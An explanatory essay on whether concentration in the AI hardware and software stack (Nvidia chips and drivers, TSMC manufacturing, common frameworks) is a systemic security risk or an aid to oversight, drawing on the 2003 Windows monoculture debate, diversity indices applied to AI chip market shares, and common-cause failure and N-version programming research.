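# Is monoculture in AI hardware and software a systemic safety risk or an aid to oversight?

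## What is a technology monoculture, and where did the argument about it begin?

A technology monoculture is a population of computer systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. The word comes from farming, where it means planting one crop, often one variety of it, across a whole region. The usual example of the danger is the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, when a single blight ruined fields of genetically identical plants. Security specialists applied the idea to computers, and in 2003 it led to a public dispute about Microsoft Windows. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. Most of the specialised chips that train and run AI models come from one American company, Nvidia, and most software for those chips relies on programs that Nvidia writes.

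Some people think this endangers everyone who uses AI, because one mistake or break-in might reach most systems at once. Others see an advantage, because identical machines are easier to repair, monitor and regulate. The balance between the risk and the benefit depends largely on which parts the systems share.

### The layers of the AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers that an AI system runs on. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economic study, treats each layer as a market with its own structure and traces the supply chain down to electricity and refined minerals. For security, it is enough to consider the layers through which a flaw or an intruder could get into an AI system.

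The bottom layer is the chip factory, which turns a finished design into a physical chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips and those of several rivals. TSMC controls the manufacturing process, while each chip's designer controls the design. Nobody can rewire a chip after it leaves the factory.

The chip is an accelerator, a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei design competing accelerators, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how to build rule-checking into AI chips. A designer who finds a fault in the circuits can fix it only in the next batch or generation of chips.

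Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip. In Nvidia GPUs from the Turing generation (2018) onwards, a small dedicated processor handles start-up and management tasks that the server's main processor used to do, according to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*. Nvidia writes the firmware and ships it inside its driver releases, and the data centre decides when to install it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's GPUs, describes how the driver loads the firmware into memory at start-up, then gives the chip the firmware's location along with cryptographic hashes, public keys and signatures, so that the chip can reject an altered copy. Servers also contain a separate management controller, with its own firmware, that lets staff monitor the machine remotely.

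The driver translates a program's requests into commands for the chip. Nvidia's has two parts. The kernel part runs inside the operating system with its full privileges, and Nvidia has published its source code since 2022, so anyone can read it and build a modified version. The user-space part does most of the translating and remains closed, but outsiders can still see the commands it sends. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) describes a way to capture them. The closed part must write to a particular address, called "ringing a doorbell", whenever it has new work for the GPU. The researchers modified the open part so that each ring paused the program, then copied out the waiting commands. The method reveals the commands but not the code that generated them.

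Nvidia designs its driver to be uniform. It says the driver on a laptop is the same one that runs the most advanced AI work in the cloud, and it requires every part of the driver to come from the same release.

The computing libraries sit above the driver and provide ready-made routines for jobs such as multiplying matrices or moving data between chips. Nvidia controls CUDA, its platform for writing and running such code. The next layer is the framework, in which developers define and train a model. Meta and several other leading developers use PyTorch, while Google uses JAX with its own accelerators, the TPUs. Both frameworks are open source, so anyone can propose a change, which the project's maintainers accept or refuse. The top layer is serving software such as vLLM, also open source, which takes in users' requests, runs the finished model and returns the answers.

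The upper layers of the stack have far more suppliers than the lower ones. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, traced all the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that companies use in production, and counted 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A handful of companies at the bottom of the stack can change what everyone runs, while any of the thousands of maintainers at the top might change a small piece of it.

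### Five terms

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail from one shared cause. An example is a driver bug that crashes two competing data centres in the same week, though neither crash causes the other.

A single point of compromise is a component whose takeover gives an attacker access to everything that relies on it. One example is the private key a vendor uses to sign firmware, because a thief who held it could write firmware that the vendor's chips would accept as genuine. By contrast, an attacker who knows about the driver bug must still reach each machine separately.

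Systemic risk is the risk that many organisations fail together and cause more harm than the same failures would separately. Suppose the two data centres serve most of a country's hospitals. If the hospitals go down together, none can follow its emergency plan of sending patients to a neighbour.

Insurers have a practical reason to distinguish such cases, because they must estimate how many claims will arrive at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, classifies each danger as a single point of failure, a correlation between otherwise independent customers, or a systemic risk arising from interactions. It classifies a weakness common to all AI agents as a correlation. The category affects the remedy, because a backup can protect against a single point of failure but won't reduce correlated losses if it has the same weakness.

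Oversight is the ability of an operator, auditor or government to see what an AI system did and to intervene. Someone can have one ability without the other. For example, the researchers who read Nvidia's command stream gained the ability to see but little ability to intervene.

### Sharing a stack and sharing a model

Much recent writing on monoculture in AI concerns models, and it is easy to confuse with the argument about chips and drivers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so that a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. They add that models from separate developers may share weaknesses too, because they seem to process information in similar ways. (Their report uses "systemic risks" more broadly than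 the definition above, for any risk that comes from the widespread use of general-purpose AI.)

A model's faults come from what it has learned. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives an example from software security, where a model that writes, defends and tests a program tends to overlook the same flaws it tends to introduce. Running the model on Google's chips instead of Nvidia's would not help. Faults in the hardware and software that run the model cause different problems, such as letting an intruder run code on the server, producing wrong arithmetic, or stopping machines.

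The two kinds of monoculture can occur separately. A company might serve one model from three makers' chips, or ten rival companies might serve ten models through one driver. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that most application developers keep a backup with a different model provider, and counts this as a protection. The backup helps when one provider's model fails, but much less when the failure is in a driver that both providers run, so insurers can rely on it less.

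### The case against Windows

On 24 September 2003 the Computer & Communications Industry Association published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists on Microsoft's dominance of personal computing. The association, a trade group, had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case, but the authors worked independently of it. The report cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. Its lead author, Dan Geer, had a doctorate in biostatistics, and its reasoning draws partly on epidemiology.

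The argument against monoculture starts with the flaws that identical computers share. Geer and colleagues held that only two kinds of computer attack threaten a whole society. One strikes something unique and essential, such as air traffic control, which a country can defend with money and trained people. The other is the cascade, in which each captured machine goes on to attack more. Nimda and Slammer, two self-spreading programs, or worms, had recently moved through Windows machines in this way. They could spread automatically, with little guesswork, because nearly every target had the same weaknesses. Spare computers of the same type protect against random breakdowns but not against a cascade, because an attack that can capture one can capture them all.

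The authors next argued that lock-in kept customers from leaving Microsoft. Microsoft tied its applications tightly to its operating system through interfaces that outsiders could not properly use, and people who needed to exchange Office documents had to own Office. The authors thought this integration also made the code more complex and therefore worse. They put Microsoft's systems at four to six times the size of competing ones, applied a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of size, and concluded that one should expect 15 to 35 times as many flaws. That figure is the weakest part of the report, because nobody had counted the flaws.

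Their evidence on patching was better. By mid-September Microsoft had issued 39 patches that year, about one every six days. Home users lacked the skill to keep up, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install untested patches. The patch that protected against Slammer had been available for six months when the worm struck.

Geer and colleagues rejected splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, which they thought would create two monopolies instead of one. They wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and to offer Office on Linux and the Macintosh at equal quality. For governments and critical industries, they proposed a hard limit of half the installed machines for any one operating system. They also disliked a then-new plan for "trusted" computers that would use cryptography to refuse to work with unapproved software. They predicted that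 security would become the stated reason for the tightest lock-in yet.

Geer lost his job at the security firm @Stake, which did business with Microsoft. Both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part in it, eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* reported in 2004. Schneier, who co-wrote the report with Geer, revisited the argument with one of its critics in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) and had second thoughts about it.

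### Aucsmith's reply

Later in 2003, the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* printed *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), an article by Geer with a reply by Dave Aucsmith, a security architect at Microsoft. The two agreed on very little. Geer compared uniform computing to a field that needs more fertiliser and pesticide every year. He argued that system administrators were doing the extra work unpaid, and he saw no answer except a variety of platforms.

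Aucsmith replied that firms standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain. A firm with its own custom applications would have to rebuild them for every platform it adopted, adding expense and complexity. He also used the biological analogy to defend standardisation. Living things vary in their defences but share basic machinery because it works efficiently. One example is the Krebs cycle, the chain of reactions by which cells draw energy from food. He thought computers were similar, with varied firewalls and antivirus programs on top of standard interfaces. And no airline buys many types of aircraft to guard against one design fault grounding its whole fleet.

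In a longer article in the same issue, *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, Aucsmith (2003) objected to two of his opponents' terms, "essentially the same software" and "cascading failures". The first objection still holds. Two machines may both run Windows but in different versions and configurations, so market share cannot establish whether they share a given flaw. The same is true of two data centres full of Nvidia chips.

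The airline comparison is less convincing than it looks. An airline with one type of aircraft risks its own business, but if regulators ground that type, passengers can fly with someone else. Geer was worried about the equivalent of every airline buying the same aircraft. Standardising can be the right choice for each firm and still leave society exposed, and Aucsmith's argument about costs does not address that possibility.

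Scott Charney, Microsoft's security strategist, raised a stronger objection in a public debate with Geer in 2004. The Slammer worm had infected a tiny fraction of one percent of the machines on the internet and still slowed the network measurably. Charney argued that if so few machines can do that, splitting the world between two operating systems achieves little, and it would take millions of varieties to make a difference. According to an audience member's notes, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (cdevers, 2004), he added that an attacker could write a program for each platform. Charney's example shows that diversity does not protect bystanders from a flood of traffic, but it is weaker evidence on whether machines on the second platform would have escaped infection.

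Customers mostly sided with Microsoft. After Slammer disrupted operations at Continental Airlines, the airline's security staff considered diversifying but found that each extra platform would need its own specialists, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). By then, Geer described the choice as either accepting uniformity and managing the same risk consistently everywhere, or abandoning uniformity to survive.

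### The two positions on AI

AI only partly resembles the Windows case. Geer and colleagues located the danger at the edges of the network, among home users with powerful machines and no training, and they trusted specialists to look after the core. Large AI systems run mostly in data centres that specialists look after, so a worm spreading between neglected desktops is a poor model of the threat. But these data centres are both valuable enough to attract a skilled attacker and very similar to one another, two traits that the 2003 report treated separately.

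People who see the uniform stack as a systemic risk point out how much depends on a few suppliers. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026) calls Nvidia's software dominance a single point of failure for the world's computing infrastructure. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), who charted links among about 9,700 organisations, warn in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that chokepoints can turn a local shock into a system-wide one. On this view, the remedy is more kinds of chips and software, with open interfaces between them.

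Some people regard monoculture as an aid to oversight because it can make systems easier to monitor, repair and regulate. A vendor can fix a flaw for all its customers with one release, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats rapid patching as an underrated reason why hidden risk stays low. Architecture & Governance's *Software Monocultures* argues that a misbehaving computer stands out among thousands of identical office machines. Governments may also find it easier to put checks into accelerators if only a few companies design them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes checks of this sort for domestic rules and international treaties.

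The first position holds only if the shared layers reach most AI systems, including many on rival chips. An attacker or an accident must also be able to trigger flaws in those layers in many places before operators install the fix. Finally, systems on a mixed stack must fail together less often, and the extra code must not add enough new flaws to cancel that gain.

The second position holds only if operators patch quickly, and the victims of Slammer had not installed a patch released six months earlier. It also depends on an AI system's work being easier to check on uniform hardware than on a mixture of chips. Where governments act through the dominant supplier, that supplier must cooperate and remain dominant. The checking tools must also be trustworthy, because an intruder who compromises a chip can falsify the reports an auditor relies on.

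## How concentrated is the AI stack, and how is diversity measured?

Whether one flaw could reach most AI systems depends on how alike those systems are, which varies by layer of the stack. Economists measure market concentration and ecologists measure species diversity using the same basic data, the types present and each type's share of the total.

### Turning shares into a number

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares:

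H = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

Here p₁ is the share of the first type, p₂ the share of the second, and so on. The index is 1 when one type has everything and falls to 1/n when n types have equal shares. Competition authorities use it to judge mergers. US regulators multiply it by 10,000, and since 2023 they have called a market highly concentrated when the result is above 1,800, or 0.18 on the scale used here.

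The index, H, is also the probability that two units picked at random are of the same type. If security flaws turn up in each type in proportion to its share, H is the average fraction of the population that a flaw would affect.

Shannon entropy comes from information theory and measures how unsure someone would be about the type of a randomly chosen unit:

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

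Entropy is zero when there is only one type, and it rises as the number of types grows and their shares become more equal. Neither the index nor entropy means much on its own, so ecologists convert both into an effective number, the number of equally common types that would give the same result. The effective number is 1/H for the index and e^S for entropy. Two types with half the population each give an effective number of 2 by either formula.

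The two measures disagree when shares are unequal, because squaring shrinks small shares. A type with 5 percent of the population adds only 0.0025 to H but 0.15 to the entropy, S. So 1/H mostly reflects the dominant types and is useful for estimating how much a single flaw could take down. Entropy gives more weight to rare types, which makes it a better guide to whether anything different would still be running afterwards.

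### AI chips at the end of 2025

*AI Chip Sales*, an open database from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many accelerators the largest designers have sold. Few of them publish the figure, so Epoch AI often infers it from revenue. It divides Nvidia's reported revenue by estimated prices, and its estimate for Google starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips. Amazon disclosed a count of its main chip, the Trainium2, and Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates for Huawei.

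To add different chips together, the database converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s.

On these estimates, Nvidia had about 65 percent of cumulative capacity at the end of 2025 and Google's TPUs about 18 percent. AMD, Amazon and Huawei held the other 17 percent. The two leaders contribute 0.65² + 0.18² = 0.455 to the index. If the other three split their 17 percent evenly, they add about 0.01, and H is 0.46. If one of them had all of it, they would add 0.03, and H would be 0.48. The effective number is therefore between 2.1 and 2.2, which means the mix of chips from these five companies is about as diverse as a market split evenly between two.

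Entropy gives a higher figure, between 2.4 and 2.9, because it weights the three small suppliers more heavily. By either measure, Nvidia is well above the limit of half the installed machines that Geer and colleagues wanted for any one operating system in critical industries.

Most of the database's uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two, and Epoch AI has made large corrections to its estimates. In early 2026 it raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36 percent, then cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Neither change moves the effective number by as much as 0.2. Nvidia's share has a much larger effect. If it were 60 percent, the effective number would be about 2.4, and at 70 percent it would be 1.9.

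Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts Nvidia at about half of the roughly 20 million chips shipped. Its share of computing capacity is larger because its chips are more powerful on average. Counted by chips, the effective number is between 2 and 3.2, depending on how the other four divide the rest. Capacity is the better weight for estimating how much AI work a failure would stop, and chip count is better for estimating how many machines would need patching.

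### Are rival chips spreading?

Google, Amazon and Huawei have all greatly increased production, but Nvidia has grown about as fast. Based on a quarterly table that Epoch AI published in January 2026, Nvidia's share of newly sold capacity stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The later cut to Amazon's figures would raise that share slightly.

Google seems to be holding its share of new AI chip sales at around a fifth, with its shipments growing about as fast as the market. Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter to two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The January table gives about 0.8 million for the third quarter of 2025, so shipments grew 2.5 times in a year, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same months. Epoch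 AI's *AI chips* gives the same growth rate for the whole market.

Forecasts are more favourable to the challengers. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports a projection that servers built on custom chips, the kind Google and Amazon design for themselves, will make up 27.8 percent of AI servers shipped in 2026. Shipments of custom chips are projected to grow by 44.6 percent over the year, compared with 16.1 percent for GPUs sold on the open market.

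Huawei matters mostly inside China. It has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least on paper specifications, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The change followed a pause in official Nvidia exports. Chinese companies owned only a little over 5 percent of world capacity at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, so even if they all switched completely to Huawei, the global index would barely change.

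### What counts as a type?

These figures all group Nvidia's chips together. That is reasonable for a driver flaw, since Nvidia ships the same driver across its range, but less so for a circuit flaw, which might affect only one generation.

The January table allows Nvidia's capacity to be split by chip generation. About 56 percent of the capacity Nvidia sold from 2022 to October 2025 was in its Blackwell generation, 41 percent in the previous one, Hopper, and 3 percent in older chips. Counting these as three types, and each other company still as one, raises the effective number for the whole market from about 2 to about 4. A circuit flaw confined to Blackwell would affect a little over a third of the world's capacity, compared with 65 percent for a flaw in every Nvidia chip.

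The split quantifies Aucsmith's objection to market share. But market share can also understate concentration, because companies that look separate in the chip market often depend on the same supplier one layer down.

TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's. Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and its chips made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. If TSMC made all the others, the effective number of manufacturers would be 1.1. Huawei's chips barely affect the index for chip designers, but they account for almost all the diversity in manufacturing.

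Customers who leave Nvidia still compete for the same factory capacity, packaging, memory and lithography equipment, according to Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026). Three companies make most of the fast memory that accelerators need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips.

Frameworks are harder to measure, because one framework can run on several makers' chips and sales figures do not record which framework a customer uses. If, hypothetically, all TPUs ran JAX and all other chips ran PyTorch, the effective number of frameworks would be 1.4, lower than the figure for chips.

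The AI stack looks far more diverse when judged by the well-known companies at the top. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading AI developers were using in December 2025, from 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The effective number of developers is 4.5 out of a possible 5.

| What counts as a type | Shares used | Effective number (1/H) |
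|---|---|---|
| Five leading AI developers, by computing power used | 28%, 26%, 19%, 16%, 10% | 4.5 |
| Chip designers, with Nvidia split by generation | Blackwell 37%, Hopper 27%, Google 18%, others | about 4 |
| Chip designers, by capacity | Nvidia 65%, Google 18%, three others 17% | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| Frameworks (made-up case) | PyTorch 82%, JAX 18% | 1.4 |
| Chip factories, by number of chips | TSMC 94%, Huawei's chain 6% | 1.1 |

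The rows describe different dangers, so averaging them would be a mistake. An earthquake that closed TSMC's factories would cut off the supply of new chips, but installed chips would keep running. A bad driver update could stop installed chips in an afternoon without affecting the factories.

Ecologists can account for partial overlap between types with a method from Leinster and Cobbold's *Measuring Diversity* (2012). It gives each pair of types a similarity score z, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The effective number is then 1 divided by the sum of pᵢ × zᵢⱼ × pⱼ over all pairs, including each type paired with itself. If every two chip designers had a similarity of 0.3, the effective number at the end of 2025 would fall from about 2.2 to 1.6. Choosing z is difficult because it would require a record of which flaws had affected more than one maker's chips.

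### Who holds the mix

A world total also doesn't show how the types are spread among owners. Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's capacity, and almost 4 million of that is in TPUs. Epoch AI describes Microsoft as relying primarily on Nvidia. Google's fleet has an effective number of about 1.5. Microsoft's would be 1.2 if Nvidia supplied nine-tenths of its fleet and AMD the rest.

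Microsoft's and Google's fleets are each more uniform than the world as a whole, but they rely mostly on different chips. If the two fleets were the same size, pooling them would give an effective number of about 2.2, higher than either has alone. A flaw in every Nvidia chip would affect nine-tenths of Microsoft's capacity and a fifth of Google's.

If every owner held the same 65 percent Nvidia mix, the global index would be the same as it is today, but the flaw would hit every owner equally hard. Which arrangement is better depends on who needs to keep operating. A hospital that uses one cloud provider would prefer that provider to have a mixed fleet. A government worried about the whole country might accept uniform fleets as long as they differed from each other and the unaffected ones had spare capacity.

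Ownership of AI computing capacity is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, so their exposure depends partly on what hardware those companies buy.

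### What developers disclose

Chip sales do not show which chips trained which models. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, tried to identify the chips used to train the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They used software to search up to three public sources for each model (its description page, research paper and code repository) for signs of particular chips. A strong clue, such as code that uses CUDA, could be enough to classify a model's hardware. When the clues were weak, a language model chose the classification.

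The researchers found signs of Nvidia hardware in 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41 percent, and no sign of any chip in at least another 40 percent. At least two-thirds of the models with any sign of a chip therefore showed signs of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's true share of all the models could be anywhere from about 40 percent to more than 80 percent, depending on which chips were used to train the models with no sign of any. That range is too wide to produce a useful index.

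Even the 41 percent figure is hard to interpret, because a repository may mention CUDA to help people run the model, which does not prove that the developer trained it on Nvidia chips. The audit also counts every model once, so a small experiment counts as much as a model that used thousands of accelerators for months.

The gaps are probably not random either. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose published documents mentioned training on Huawei's chips. Press reports say DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has used them too, but its model descriptions and technical reports do not mention them. Audits of this kind may therefore make the world look more dependent on Nvidia than it is. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic have each been linked publicly with Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, but neither says how much it uses each. The chips that run models after training are just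 as poorly documented, which matters because the same model can behave differently on different hardware.

### Counting the flaws an attacker needs

Shares measure how much of a population has something in common, but not how the machines connect, which is what matters to an intruder. In *Network Diversity* (2016), Mengyuan Zhang, Lingyu Wang and colleagues proposed three measures that account for those connections.

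Their first measure divides the effective number of software types, calculated from entropy, by the number of copies installed in the network. It is still a measure of shares. The second divides the fewest distinct flaws an attacker needs on any route from the starting point to a target by the number of steps on the shortest route. The third divides the attacker's chance of success if no flaw could be used twice by the chance when reuse is possible.

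To illustrate the second measure, suppose a company keeps a valuable model on a storage server, and an intruder must break into a public-facing machine, then a management machine, then the server itself. If all three have the same flaw, the intruder needs to find only that one, and the score is 1/3. If each has a different flaw, the intruder must find three, and the score is 1.

If the company now has 30 machines, ten each of three types, its effective number is 3 however it arranges them. But if the machines on any one route are all the same type, a single flaw is still enough to reach the model, and the score stays at 1/3. Adding a fourth type on a parallel route would not help, because the score depends only on the easiest route.

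For attacks meant to do damage on a global scale, the share of AI capacity exposed to a flaw is a crude but sufficient measure, because the attacker does not need to reach any particular server. At the end of 2025, a flaw common to all Nvidia chips would have affected more than half of the world's AI capacity, and a second flaw common to all TPUs would have raised the total to 83 percent. These are upper limits, since few flaws affect every generation and configuration, and some operators will already have installed the fix.

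The measures of Zhang and colleagues require a map of the network and a list of the software on each machine. A data centre's operator can assemble both, but regulators and insurers usually cannot, so they compare cloud providers' exposure using little more than estimates of how many chips each has bought.

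## How much does redundancy help when the copies fail together?

A count of chips shows how much computing capacity a flaw in one maker's products could take out, but not whether the rest would keep running. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have studied that problem for half a century because their designs rely on backups. They have found that a backup usually helps much less than multiplying the failure probabilities suggests.

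### Two channels and one shared cause

Suppose a safety system has two channels, each a complete set of equipment that can do the job alone. Each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, a demand being an occasion when someone needs it to work. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

The beta-factor model drops the assumption of independence. It assigns a fraction of each channel's failures, written β, to causes that disable both channels at once, such as a flood or a mistake in their common design. With β at 10 percent, each channel's failure probability splits into two parts:

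shared causes: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

separate causes: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009

The pair fails if a shared cause strikes, or if both channels happen to fail separately:

0.0001 + 0.0009² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

The pair now fails about once in 10,000 demands, which is a hundred times as often as the independent pair and only ten times less often than a single channel. Nearly all of the risk comes from shared causes, so a third channel of the same kind would make almost no difference. Cutting β to 1 percent would reduce the pair's failure rate to about one in 91,000 demands. Even if only one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause, the pair would fail twice as often as an independent pair.

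The international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests this model and includes a method for choosing β. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel, whereas a clogged water intake might stop two pumps out of four. Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* reports that most risk studies of US nuclear plants use models with more parameters. The alpha-factor model estimates what fraction of failure events involve one component, two components, and so on. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of such events for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and has updated the estimates since the early 2000s. Pumps, valves and generators have very different factors.

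Nobody seems to publish a comparable record for AI accelerators. Anyone who puts a β on two AI stacks today is guessing.

### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

Software does not wear out as pumps do. A program that gives the wrong answer to some input will give it again whenever it receives that input, and so will every copy. In 1978, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, the programs run on the same input, and a voter selects the majority answer. The method could make software extremely reliable if the programs failed independently.

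Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written programs probably won't fail independently. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the proportion that would fail on input x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of x.

If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both their programs fail on input x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

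P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ], the mean difficulty, is the chance that a single program fails. Its square is the chance that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and cannot be negative. So even programs written in complete isolation fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally difficult.

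Suppose again that a program fails on one input in 1,000, but that all failures occur on the hardest 1 percent of inputs, where each program independently has a 10 percent chance of failing. A single program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of them, or one in 10,000, the same as with a β of 10 percent. When one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other program's chance of failing is 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If instead every program failed on the same 0.1 percent of inputs, the second program would not reduce the failure rate at all.

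Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how well majority voting would perform. Having no data on difficulty, they made up a distribution that they thought realistic, in which the average program fails on two of every 10,000 inputs. Under that distribution, it took 17 programs to get the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if programs failed independently. On an input that 60 percent of programmers would get wrong, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

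### Forcing the versions apart

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let a project manager make the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the formula becomes

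P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. With negative covariance, the pair does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

In the example above, suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard for each method. If the same inputs are hard for both, the programs fail together on one input in 10,000. If half of them are, they fail together on one in 20,000, and if none are, they never fail together. To fail together as rarely as independent programs would, the two methods could share no more than 1 percent of their hard inputs, which would be difficult for two teams solving the same problem to achieve.

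Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review the evidence for negative covariance and find little beyond one rather contrived experiment in which researchers planted the errors themselves. They also point out that a bad method is not worth using just because it is very different. Suppose programs written by method B fail on 20 percent of the inputs that are hard for method A, and on many others. A mixed pair would then fail together twice as often as two programs written by method A. The same could happen to an AI company that adds a new, unreliable chip platform for variety.

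With three channels and a majority vote, using different programs could help or hurt. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of programs, and in some theoretical cases three identical copies beat three different programs.

### The missile-interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with one another.

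Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each student's program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more random tests and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program. A single wrong value among the 241 in the output counted as a failure.

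The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in 1,000. The programs averaged 702 failures per million tests, and one program caused half of the failures.

Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate the chance that two or more of the 27 would fail on the same test if failures were independent. Over a million tests, the expected number of these joint failures is about 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

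The mistakes that made programs fail together were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, often from different universities. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

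Voting still helped on average. The counts in their paper imply that the average trio of programs would fail about 37 times per million, one-nineteenth of the average for single programs. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some trios were worse than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular trio will be more reliable than a single program.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. It is fair to object that the programmers were students, that the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and that everyone solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other software. They claimed only that nobody can calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that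 the programs fail independently, not that it never works.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing 27 programs used to be expensive but is now cheap. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) to produce 69 attempts at the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million-test trial.

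More than half of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

The variety was mostly superficial. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, in which both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of the pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was geometrical, so switching languages would not remove it. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger.

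Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible trios and took majority votes. Average failures fell from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for trios. Independence would have done far better. A trio is wrong when at least two of its three programs fail, and there are three ways to choose the two, so the chance is roughly

3 × 0.000387² ≈ 0.00000045

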